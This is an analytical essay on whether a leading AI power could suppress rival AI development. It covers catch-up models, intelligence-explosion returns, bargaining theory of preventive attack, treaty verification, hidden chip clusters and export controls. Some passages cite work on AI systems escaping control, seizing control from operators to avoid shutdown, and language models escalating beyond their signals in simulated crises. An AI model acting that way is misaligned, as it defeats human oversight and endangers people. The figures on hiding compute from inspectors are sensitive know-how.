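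Kokotajlo's point about spies is convincing for know-how, which has to pass through people. It is weaker for weights, because whoever stole them would have the automated researchers too. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) cite a scale of five security levels on which AI companies are at level 2 or 3. A company at level 5 could withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They doubt that a company could reach level 4 or 5 in a few months. A leader that entered an intelligence explosion with poor security might have to hope that its AI could fix the problem before someone stole its weights.

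In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, which closes a fixed share of the gap each month. In a simplified example with invented numbers, the leader is 40 points ahead on some scale of capability, the follower's own research adds 1 point a month, and diffusion closes a tenth of the gap each month. At first, the follower gains 5 points a month, 4 of them through diffusion. At that pace, 40 points is an eight-month lead. But if the leader stops advancing, the follower needs about 16 months to catch up, because diffusion adds less as the gap shrinks.

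If the leader instead keeps gaining 3 points a month, the gap shrinks to 20 points and stays there. At that gap, the follower gains 2 points a month from copying and 1 from its own research, which matches the leader's pace. The follower can overtake the leader only if its own research adds more points a month than the leader gains. If diffusion were half as fast, the gap would settle at 40 points.

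Gan's full model includes growing compute and research that speeds up as AI improves. A follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, and halving diffusion adds 2.9 months. A follower with as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months, even without copying anything. This is shorter than the six-month lag because the follower has more chips than the leader had at the same stage. These numbers depend on assumptions, including the six-month lag, taken from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI scenarios. In the model, diffusion provides 81 per cent of the follower's progress at the start, but nobody has measured that share directly.

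A leader can thus stay ahead indefinitely without stopping anyone, as long as it keeps improving. This helps a government that wants to remain first, but is less useful to anyone trying to stop rival development. A rival that stays 20 points behind a leader gaining 3 points a month also gains 3 points a month, so it will reach any fixed level of danger about seven months after the leader does.

### Close followers

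Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether there is some capability level N at which an AI dominates everyone who has reached only level N − 1. If capability rises smoothly, no single step may be enough for dominance. A level 30 AI might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. They note that military strength may also depend on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, which better AI can't produce immediately.

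The argument makes sudden victory by a small margin less likely, but fast, smooth progress can still produce a large margin. Suppose a system needs a gap of 15 levels to dominate, and the leader is six months ahead. The leader has that gap if each level takes less than about 12 days, but at one level a month it is only six levels ahead.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that an intelligence explosion could open a gap of that kind. They argue, however, that such rapid development would make people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no state would have the decisive advantage. That is a good reason for a government not to race, but it does not show that rival projects would survive, since an AI that had escaped control might suppress them itself.

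### When AI improves its own software

The models so far take the pace of progress as given or assume that progress speeds up further progress. In a software intelligence explosion, AI would improve AI through better algorithms, data and code alone, while the number of chips stayed the same. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that new software can be used for further AI research almost immediately, whereas new chips take years of construction and manufacturing. Once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ.

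Good ideas also get harder to find. Whether the loop accelerates depends on a number called r, the returns to research effort. In the simplest version of the model, r is how many times the AI workforce doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Above 1, progress speeds up, and below 1, it slows down. Suppose the first doubling of the workforce takes 12 months and a follower is 12 months behind:

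| | r = 1.5 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Second doubling takes | 9.5 months | 24 months |
| Third doubling takes | 7.6 months | 48 months |
| Leader's workforce relative to follower's after first doubling | 2 times | 2 times |
| After third doubling | 2.8 times | 1.14 times |
| After sixth doubling | 6 times | 1.02 times |

The follower stays a year behind in both cases. That year matters more and more when r is 1.5, but soon hardly matters when r is 0.5. Diminishing returns can therefore let a follower nearly catch up in capability without making up any time.

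Chan and colleagues report central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. The estimates come from limited historical data and are very uncertain.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, splits r into two parts. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research each chip produces on those tasks. Efficiency alone isn't enough, because the tasks left to humans eventually limit the pace of research. Capability alone only spreads the same chips over more tasks. An explosion therefore requires the returns to both to exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95 per cent range of 0.45 to 2.52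 for efficiency. An explosion occurs in 49 per cent of the simulations. The model counts only the chips that run automated researchers, so the 49 per cent doesn't account for the chance that a shortage of chips for experiments or training would prevent an explosion.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether more researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. In the basic model they can. If that model is right, a lead in software could grow without more chips. In a second model, which accounts for the growing size of the most advanced systems, more researchers are of little use without more chips, and vice versa. If the second model is right, a leader with a million AI researchers would have most of them waiting for experiments to run. A follower with as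 many chips could stay close, so the leader would need to control chips to pull away.

The time each round of self-improvement takes also limits growth. Ord shows that, however large the gain from each round, progress can't approach infinity in a finite time unless the rounds keep getting shorter, approaching zero length. Some rounds take seconds, such as an AI rewriting the software tools it works with, but these improve only a small part of the system. Designing better pre-training takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-printing technology could take decades. Ord thinks it likely that growth would accelerate until the rounds could get no shorter, continue at a fast exponential rate and then level off. During the exponential phase, a lead of fixed length makes the leader more capable than the follower by a fixed multiple. If capability doubles every month, for example,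 a leader six months ahead is 64 times as capable. Once the leader levels off, the follower closes the gap unless its own progress levels off at a lower point.

The leader might still have a lot of room to improve. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a very rough estimate that language models need 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain does by adulthood, and it may be possible to learn much more efficiently than the brain. But room for improvement doesn't guarantee fast progress. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* puts the chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year at about 60 per cent, and more than ten years at about 20 per cent. At three years of progress per year, a six-month lead equals about 18 months of progress at the present pace. At ten, it equals five years, still well short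 of the 30 years that Kokotajlo thought decisive.

If better software isn't enough to drive an intelligence explosion, AI might also need to design better chips and build more factories. *Three types of intelligence explosion* calls this a full-stack explosion and predicts that it would spread power more widely across the industrial base. China and the Gulf states would be more likely to take part, because they have strong industries and looser rules. The leader would depend on factories, power plants and suppliers that it might not control, and its rivals would have more time to see what it was doing.

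## A bargaining model of when suppression pays

A leader whose rivals are catching up has to decide whether to use its advantage while it still has one. Attacking their projects would waste money, chips and possibly lives, so both sides could do better with a deal that divided the benefits of advanced AI. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states go to war when such deals nearly always exist. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. The stronger has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. The stronger state expects 70 from a war and the weaker expects 10, so any division that gives the stronger between 70 and 90 is better for both.

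Fearon found two main reasons why rational governments might still fight. One is that a government may need to keep its strengths secret. Before it went to war with Russia in 1904, Japan knew that its army was better than Russia believed, but explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely. An AI project that had found a way into its rivals' computers would have a similar problem, because showing that it could get in would let them block it.

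The other reason is the commitment problem, which is that a side that is growing stronger can't bind itself not to use its strength later. In 1914, German and Austrian leaders feared the growth of Russia's army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans to avoid a preventive attack, but everyone could see that it would have little reason to keep the promise once it was stronger. Fearon points out that a declining state may fight now even if it doesn't expect to be invaded later, because it fears the peace it will have to accept. The usual remedy is to keep promises for the sake of future dealings, but this fails if the loser won't be around to punish a broken promise.

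*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both reasons to a race for superintelligence and considers the commitment problem the greater danger.

### Three illustrative cases

A small model based on Fearon's shows when the problem leads to an attack. The model has one leader and one rival, and all the benefits of advanced AI are worth 1 in each period. The leader values each period at 0.9 times the one before, so the whole future is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 today. If the leader attacks now, it wins everything for good with probability p and otherwise gets nothing. The attack reduces its payoff by c either way, so attacking is worth 10p − c. If the leader waits, its chance of winning changes to q from the next period on.

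To prevent an attack now, the rival can offer the leader at most the whole of the present period, which is worth 1. After that, it will offer only enough to deter an attack, which is 10q − c, or nothing if the leader would no longer gain from attacking. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × max(0, 10q − c) to the leader. The numbers below are only illustrations.

| | p | q | c | Attack now | Wait (at most) | Leader's choice |
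|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapidly closing lead | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 | 7 | 3.7 | Attack |
| Slowly closing lead | 0.45 | 0.4 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.7 | Bargain |
| Very costly attack | 0.8 | 0.4 | 7.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Bargain |

When the lead is shrinking rapidly, a deal that gave the leader 7.5 and the rival 2.5 would be better for both than a fight, from which the rival can expect no more than 2. But the rival will have no reason to keep making payments once it has caught up, so the leader can count on only 3.7 of the 7.5 it is offered.

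Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a more general condition. Fighting breaks out when power shifts in one period by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. Powell also lets the rival credibly promise more, namely everything except what it could later win by force. If the rival would also lose 1 in an attack, waiting could then be worth up to 5.5 to a leader whose lead is closing rapidly, which is still less than 7. If p and q are equal, no power shifts and the leader never gains by attacking, however strong it is.

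### What feasibility does to a multipolar world

With q = 0.4 and c = 1, the leader attacks if p is above 0.47 but not if it is below. An attempt at suppression can therefore be worth making even if it will probably fail. Just above the threshold, about 53 per cent of attacks would fail, and each failure would turn several wary powers into damaged and hostile ones.

At the other extreme, suppression might work almost perfectly and keep working. If p and q are both 0.95, attacking is worth 8.5 and waiting is worth up to 8.65. The leader has no reason to hurry, and the rival has little choice but to accept its terms. A multipolar world is therefore most stable when suppression clearly fails, and a singleton is most stable when suppression clearly works and will keep working. The dangerous case is in between, when suppression might work this year but probably won't next year.

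The leader may also be the side that is growing stronger. Suppose its rival expects it to reach superintelligence in the next period and become unbeatable. Waiting is then worth at most 1 to the rival, so if an attack brings losses of 1, the rival does better to attack whenever its chance of success is above 20 per cent. If the losses are 7.5, perhaps because an attack risks nuclear war, the chance has to be above 85 per cent. A rival will accept worse odds when it expects the leader's monopoly to be more complete.

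All these choices depend on what each side believes. A leader that puts p at 0.8 will attack even if the true figure is 0.2, and it will lose four times out of five. Similarly, *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) argues that adversaries of the United States might attack because they feared an AI-enabled decisive strategic advantage, even if such an advantage was technically impossible. The RAND study *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, as quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2025), says preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. In the model, those beliefs amount to expecting a large and sudden fall in the rival's chances. Patell and Guest place the RAND study among the more sceptical about how likely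 such a war is.

States may also have little time to correct a mistake. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), AI policy researcher Miles Brundage notes that the Cold War became fairly stable only after years of diplomacy and strategic thinking. AI could change the situation within weeks or months, and a state might feel it had to strike first on incomplete information.

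Doubt can also make an attack less likely. If the rival thinks a monopoly is only half likely, and that it would otherwise have a 40 per cent chance of winning a later fight, it needs a 34 per cent chance of success before attacking now, up from 20 per cent. Patell and Guest likewise argue that reassurance gets easier if adversaries are unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is about to get one, or whether it would use it.

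Powell describes another route to war that requires no shift in power. Deterring a rival forever may cost more than eliminating it once. In 1953, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of permanently deterring the Soviet Union could "either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". A leader that spent 0.2 per period guarding against a rival would spend 2 over the whole future, twice the cost of a cheap attack. But victory saves this money only if the leader can then stop guarding, which a lasting ban on AI would not allow.

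### Where the model fits AI badly

An AI might care about the distant future much more than a government does. In the example of the slowly closing lead, where p is 0.45 and q is 0.4, raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the value of the future from 10 to 100. Attacking is then worth 44 and waiting at most 39.6, so the patient leader attacks where the impatient one would have bargained. The small decline from p to q matters more to a leader that gives more weight to later periods. The patient leader still attacks if the cost of attacking also rises tenfold.

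The model also treats each side as a single decision-maker. Powell shows that a governing faction might choose a war that leaves its country worse off if victory would help the faction stay in power. The head of an AI company who expected the government to seize it might reason the same way. Bostrom's united AI would fit this assumption better, but it would probably have several rivals, and fighting one of them could leave it vulnerable to the others.

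States in Fearon's model can't make binding commitments. Rendall and colleagues note that advanced AI might allow countries to do so, which would remove the main cause of war in the model. It is unclear whether such a commitment would also bind later AI systems. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three language models reasoned explicitly about commitment in 62 to 85 per cent of games. But above the lowest levels of escalation, one of them, Claude, usually went further than it had signalled.

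An AI and its human operators may face the problem before any two states do. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a game in which the humans can trust the AI or try to shut it down, and the AI can stay peaceful or seize control. The game has two stable outcomes, one peaceful and one in which both sides attack, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do. An AI that expected a shutdown might therefore try to seize control from its operators before it was strong enough to suppress anyone else.

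### Making promises believable

Slowing the shift in power can remove the leader's reason to attack. In the model, a leader whose chance of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.4 in one period will attack. If the chance falls by 3 percentage points a period instead, it takes about 14 periods to reach 0.4, and the leader never gains by attacking because the two sides can adjust their terms a little each period. A software intelligence explosion would speed up the shift, and could fit years of change into the time it takes to arrange a diplomatic meeting.

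A rising side can also give away some of its new strength. Fearon mentions the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let others gain some too, so that they had less reason to attack. A rival that was catching up in AI could hand over chips or accept a limit on its own data centres. To prevent the attack in the rapidly closing case, it would have to keep the leader's later chance of winning at about 0.77. That would mean giving up nearly all of its gain, though this might still be better than losing everything.

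The kind of thing the two sides share matters as much as the amount. Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands in 1939 partly because it thought he would use them to demand more. Chips pose the same problem because they bring in income but can also train the next model. Cheap medicines or a share of profits would be safer to hand over, but a promise of future profits could be broken.

Patell and Guest examine how the United States could make its own promises believable. The penalty has to fall only on a government that breaks its word. Spending money to show good faith wouldn't work, because a government that planned to crush its adversaries would gain even more than an honest one from keeping them calm, and would willingly spend the same amount. One proposal is to keep a large number of American AI chips in a country that the United States doesn't control. American companies could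 use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. Another is a switch that automatically cuts power to important military data centres when it detects an American first strike.

Both proposals have serious weaknesses. The chips would have to be worth more than the chance to dominate the world, and a country with superintelligence might take them back by force. An adversary could try to set off the power switch with a fake attack. Verified limits on what AI systems can do don't depend on the value of the chips, but inspectors would have to show that known systems lacked the dangerous abilities and that no secret systems existed. Even then, a harmless system might help build a harmful successor, or invent a weapon that worked without it. Patell and Guest conclude that restraint would be hard to make credible if everyone were certain that the United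 States was about to gain overwhelming power.

### Could self-interest produce a moratorium?

An agreed pause would hold back both sides. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask whether two states would choose one purely out of self-interest. In their model, each state either races towards superintelligence or pauses to make it safe. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If a racing state wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, in which case both states lose C.

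Take two equal states, a winner who takes everything (W = 1) and little uncertainty about the technology. Racing against a state that pauses raises the racer's chance of winning from 50 to about 82 per cent. The formulas then give three ranges:

- If C is below about 1.6, each state races whatever the other does.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause, and race if it doesn't.
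- Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races.

If the winner's advantage falls to 0.7, the thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. So the harder it is for a winner to suppress or dominate the loser, the easier it is to agree on a pause. Unequal states have more trouble agreeing on one. If the front-runner would win 80 per cent of the time when both pause, it would accept a mutual pause at almost any C, but the laggard will break the pause unless C is above about 3.1.

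Roussel and colleagues argue that states are coming to see a loss of control as more costly, citing expert letters, opinion polls and the government safety institutes founded since 2023. This evidence shows growing concern, but it doesn't show how a president would weigh a catastrophe against beating a rival, which is what C measures. They estimated the 15 per cent themselves from surveys of researchers. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that adding existential and systemic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

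The model's moratorium is temporary, since one of the two pausing states still goes on to win the race. Each state chooses once, so neither can respond if it catches the other cheating. Roussel and colleagues expect a pause to be harder to sustain with more than two states. They also assume that the race ends as soon as one state has superintelligence, but acknowledge that the loser might carry on. The winner would then have to stop the loser by force or live with a second superintelligence, which might also escape control.

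## Engineering studies of what a worldwide ban would have to monitor and disable

The most detailed accounts of how an enforcer could find the chips, data centres, files and people behind AI development, and shut that development down, come from researchers who want governments to agree on a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a full draft treaty with a commentary on how to enforce it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways to check that countries keep such agreements and tests its findings through interviews with 18 experts.

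Both studies assume that most governments cooperate, even if some cheat. A suppressor would want everyone else to stop while it carried on, so it could expect far less help. It would have the same targets, but many of the methods for finding them would no longer work.

### The draft treaty's limits

Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit training runs by the total number of operations they used. It would ban runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission. The coalition would cap further training of existing models at 10^23 operations.

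These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and by mid-2025 developers had made 50 to 100 models using more than 10^24 operations each. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and because better methods keep raising what developers can get from the same amount of computation.

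Owners would also have to register any linked set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s and keep it in a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. The threshold is based on how long a training run would take. On the treaty's assumptions, 16 H100s reach 10^22 operations in about a week but need two years to reach 10^24.

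By the same arithmetic, a legal, unmonitored cluster of 16 chips could reach the treaty's 10^23 limit on further training in 73 days. Someone could therefore break the treaty by training an open-weight model further on such a cluster.

### Finding chips and data centres

Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* (2026) uses sales to estimate that the world's stock of AI chips was equivalent to 20.2 million H100s on 31 March 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the figure draws on company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports for five large chip designers. It includes some chips that owners have not yet installed and does not subtract those they have retired. Most of the underlying estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

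A government could do better by demanding sales records from chip makers and server builders and comparing them with what owners declare. Smuggled chips would be missing from the declarations, and so would chips falsely reported as broken. A company with 200,000 chips could hide 10,000 by claiming that 5 per cent had failed. To prevent this, under the treaty a broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors oversee its destruction.

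Inspectors can disable a registered chip by switching it off and checking that it stays off, or by destroying it. An owner who hides chips in time can install them in another building with enough power. Scher and colleagues think a country that lost both its chips and its access to chip factories might take a decade or more to build what it needed for advanced AI.

Large data centres are the easiest targets to find. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers find leads in news reports, company announcements and social media, then study satellite images and building permits. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses such methods to estimate that a Huawei site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents, supplies them with 170 megawatts and cost $6.4 billion. The researchers concluded that one building was operating partly because coloured blurs over its cooling fans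 suggested that the fans were moving.

Epoch AI is a small organisation, but by looking harder it raised its tracker's coverage of the world's AI compute from about 26 per cent in March 2026 to 44 per cent by September. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find.

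A large data centre also depends on power lines and cooling equipment that an attacker could cut or sabotage. The sites in Epoch AI's tracker took between just over a year and about 3.6 years from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). An owner who saved the chips could recover faster by moving them into an existing building.

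### What 10,000 hidden chips could do

Suppose a rival hides 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. That is about 40 per cent of an H100's rated speed at 16-bit precision, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Together they perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second. A run of 10^25 operations, ten times the treaty's limit, would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

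The table applies the same speed to other cluster sizes and adds the treaty's schedule for registering them.

| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^25 operations | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 289 days | 8 years | Day 100 |
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | Year 2 |

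Scher and colleagues assume chips about two and a half times as fast, running at lower precision. At that speed, a banned run would take 11.7 days on 1,000 chips and 117 days on 100 chips. Both runs would finish just after the deadlines for registering the chips, so any search would have to be quick.

Ten thousand chips are about 0.05 per cent of the world's stock. An enforcer that located 99.9 per cent of all AI chips would still miss about 20,000, enough for two such clusters. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025. If it reached about 15 million H100-equivalents, chip makers added around 27,000 a day, so the hidden cluster amounts to less than half a day's deliveries.

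The cluster would be hard to identify by its power use. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that cooling and other equipment roughly double a data centre's total. The cluster would therefore draw about 14 megawatts, as many factories do. Older or less efficient chips would need more. At Horinger's ratio of power to computing, the cluster would draw 21 megawatts before cooling. More efficient chips would make a cluster easier to hide, which is one reason the treaty bans research on them.

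A run of 10^25 operations would not necessarily produce a dangerous system. Anthropic says most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 operations, and a run of that size would take the hidden cluster about 290 days. The table also leaves out the many experiments developers do before a large run. But the amount of computation needed for a given ability keeps falling, so a cluster that is too small now might be large enough later.

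### Checking what known chips are doing

A government that has found a data centre still has to find out whether the centre is running an old model or training a new one. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a copy of the weights they are working on, and that their owners keep records of the training. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips and check the saved copies against the records.

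If a secret run used 10,000 of a million registered chips, each chip the inspectors picked would have a 1 per cent chance of belonging to the run, and a sample of 300 would give them about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. But sampling can't find a chip that is missing from the register, so Shavit's proposal also required tracking chips from the factory onwards.

Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four checks: that owners describe their computing honestly, that the declared work follows the rules, that known data centres do nothing undeclared, and that no hidden ones exist. A cheat will exploit whichever check is weakest. If inspectors would catch 99 per cent of false declarations but only 60 per cent of hidden data centres, a cheat would build a hidden one.

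They describe six ways of making these checks, which they call layers:

- **Features built into chips.** "Secure boot" lets a chip run only approved system software. That software could record what the chip did and sign the record so that nobody could alter it unnoticed.
- **Network taps.** Devices on the cables between chips would copy the data passing through, and inspectors would compare it with the declared work.
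- **Sensors.** Meters would measure things like power use. Inspectors would repeat part of the declared work on a trusted computer, then check whether the declared work accounted for everything the chips had done.
- **Whistleblowers.** Staff would have protected ways to report violations.
- **Interviews.** Inspectors would question staff and look for inconsistencies.
- **National intelligence.** Governments would use spies, intercepted communications and hacking.

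If three of these layers each independently missed a fifth of violations, fewer than 1 per cent would escape all three. But a government that controls the buildings, threatens the staff and makes its own chips could defeat several layers at once. Baker and colleagues also expect that violators could get round the first three layers until engineers develop and test them much further. The last three are available now, though how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

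Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that on-chip monitoring secure enough to resist a state would take two to five years to develop, and reported in 2025 that they knew of little progress. Until such monitoring exists, they would rely on on-site inspectors. A simpler measure is to connect chips with slow cables. With the methods of 2025, training required chips to exchange far more data than running a model did, so slow cables would block training but allow ordinary use.

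### Weights, methods and people

A trained model's weights fit on a few hard drives. An enforcer might find copies by searching servers or recruiting staff, but could never be sure of having found them all, and anyone with one surviving copy could make more. A thorough enforcer would therefore have to control the chips that could run the model. The treaty accepts that people will go on using open-weight models released before it came into force, and tries only to stop them from improving those models much.

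This works only if existing models are fairly harmless. Scher and colleagues warn that once a model can do much of AI research, governments would have to monitor how people use models as well as how they train them. They think monitoring use would be more intrusive, and are unsure how hard it would be. In August 2025, they judged that existing models were not obviously this good at AI research, but models have become much more capable since.

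The treaty bans only new research, because nobody can withdraw methods that thousands of researchers have already read. The ban covers work that would make general-purpose AI cheaper to train, let developers train it outside monitored sites, or improve AI chips. Members could not fund, publish or teach such work. The American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set some precedent by making information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it.

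Inspectors could sometimes detect banned research indirectly. Medium-sized training runs would be allowed to use only techniques on an approved list, so a new technique in one of them would suggest that somebody had broken the ban. But Scher and colleagues admit that a few people working on a different approach with ordinary computers might escape notice. Even if an enforcer suppressed a discovery, someone else could make it again.

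Skilled people are easier to identify. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors to six leading models, and from this estimated that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. Perhaps a few hundred of them are critical. Governments could track where these people work, interview them, and place auditors in the organisations most likely to break the rules. Governments could also pay them to do other work, as an international centre did with former Soviet weapons scientists from 1994.

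New experts take years to train, but a rival could recruit from the about 70,000 people who attend the leading AI conferences. A model that could do research would also replace some experts. Controlling experts may therefore slow a rival that lacks good models much more than one that already has them.

### Enforcement without consent

Most of these methods need the host government's permission. Without it, inspectors could not enter buildings, interview staff or install devices on cables, and there would be no accurate registers. A chip maker could build in monitoring without asking its customers, but this would not affect a state that made its own chips. Owners of existing chips could decline the software update that reported the chips' location.

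An enforcer would still have satellites, spies, intercepted communications and information from foreign suppliers. An AI could analyse this material far faster than human analysts. It might also replace an inspector's visit by breaking into a data centre's computers, though not if they were cut off from outside networks. Outside evidence is better at showing that a data centre exists than what it is doing. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government can't know how China uses its compute without something like a rule requiring sellers to check who their customers are.

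False alarms are also much more serious without inspections. Suppose a country has 1,000 industrial sites that draw about as much power as a hidden cluster, and one of them contains it. A detection method that is right 95 per cent of the time would probably flag the real site and about 50 others. Inspectors could visit them all, but this would take more than two years because the treaty allows only 20 surprise inspections a year in each country. An attacker without inspectors would have to gather better intelligence, strike dozens of factories or risk leaving the cluster intact.

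If sanctions and diplomacy failed, or there was no time for them, the treaty would allow members to sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment of a country trying to build superintelligence. Other members would agree not to retaliate, a promise that a suppressor acting alone would not have. Even under the treaty, surprise inspections would need the agreement of both the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of itself. They would then have to rely on spying on each other.

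Earlier negotiations over nuclear tests had a similar problem. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered to allow three inspections a year under a complete test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites, where they might also spy. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

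Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not the results of technical calculations. Better technology might not settle the matter for AI, because improved analysis would let inspectors learn more secrets from each visit, giving the host more reason to refuse them. The negotiators of 1963 had to worry about a few missed tests, but someone trying to stop every rival could accept much less doubt, because a single missed project might overtake them.

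Consent also depends on what each side expects to gain. Daley thinks two powers might agree to warn each other of large training runs if neither expected a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. If a lead could bring a monopoly, the leader would have little reason to give up secrecy. The other countries would also have reason to refuse, since an attacker could use an accurate register of data centres to choose targets. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, but each could deter an attack on its own bases.

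A permanent ban would be harder still. Baker and colleagues think it is probably not viable to hold any fixed limit on compute or AI ability indefinitely, because chips get better and more numerous, and developers need fewer operations to get the same result. They see monitoring as a way to gain time to build defences. Slowing chip production and restricting some research could gain more time. A suppressor that wanted a permanent monopoly would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually perhaps ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor ordinary computers, and don't think anyone should.

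In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagined a technology so easy to make that almost anyone could use it to destroy a city. He suggested that preventing this might require everyone to wear a device with cameras and microphones, while AI screened the recordings and alerted officers who could step in within minutes. He offered this as a thought experiment and recognised that a tyrant could abuse such a system.

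A superintelligence would be well suited to screening the recordings, but it would also need people in every country to wear the devices and officers ready to act on its alerts. Bostrom thought that policing individuals would not be enough if states themselves were the danger, and that stopping states would take some form of global governance strong enough to overrule them.

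## Export controls as a test of cutting off chips

A rival can copy model weights and hire researchers, but chips are physical goods that it has to obtain or make. Since October 2022, the United States has tried to keep the best AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. These controls are the closest anyone has come to denying a rival the means to build advanced AI. Their goal was much more modest than stopping all rival development, because American officials wanted to slow one country and left their own companies free to compete.

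### How a chip gets made

Nvidia, an American company, dominates chip design, the first step in production. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will sell 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will produce about 1.5 million weaker chips, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s.

A factory then uses light to print the design onto a silicon wafer, a process called lithography. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells machines that print with it. Factories can make fairly advanced chips with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, but they have to print some layers in several passes, which is slower and costs more.

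TSMC of Taiwan makes chips for Nvidia and most other leading designers. The process it uses for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, fits 113 million into the same area.

The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. Without enough of it, the processor sits idle waiting for data. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all the world's supply. In the last step, packaging, a manufacturer connects the processors and memory with thousands of tiny wires. TSMC dominates this step too. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, which tracks what the leading designers use, counts advanced wafers and packaging only from TSMC.

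This concentration makes denial look possible. A government with influence over ASML, TSMC and three memory companies could cut off a country's supply of new chips without finding any data centres. American law helps because, under the "foreign direct product rule", the United States claims authority over many goods that foreign companies make with American technology.

### Four years of changing rules

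The United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019. It introduced its first general controls on advanced chips on 7 October 2022, according to *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs them.

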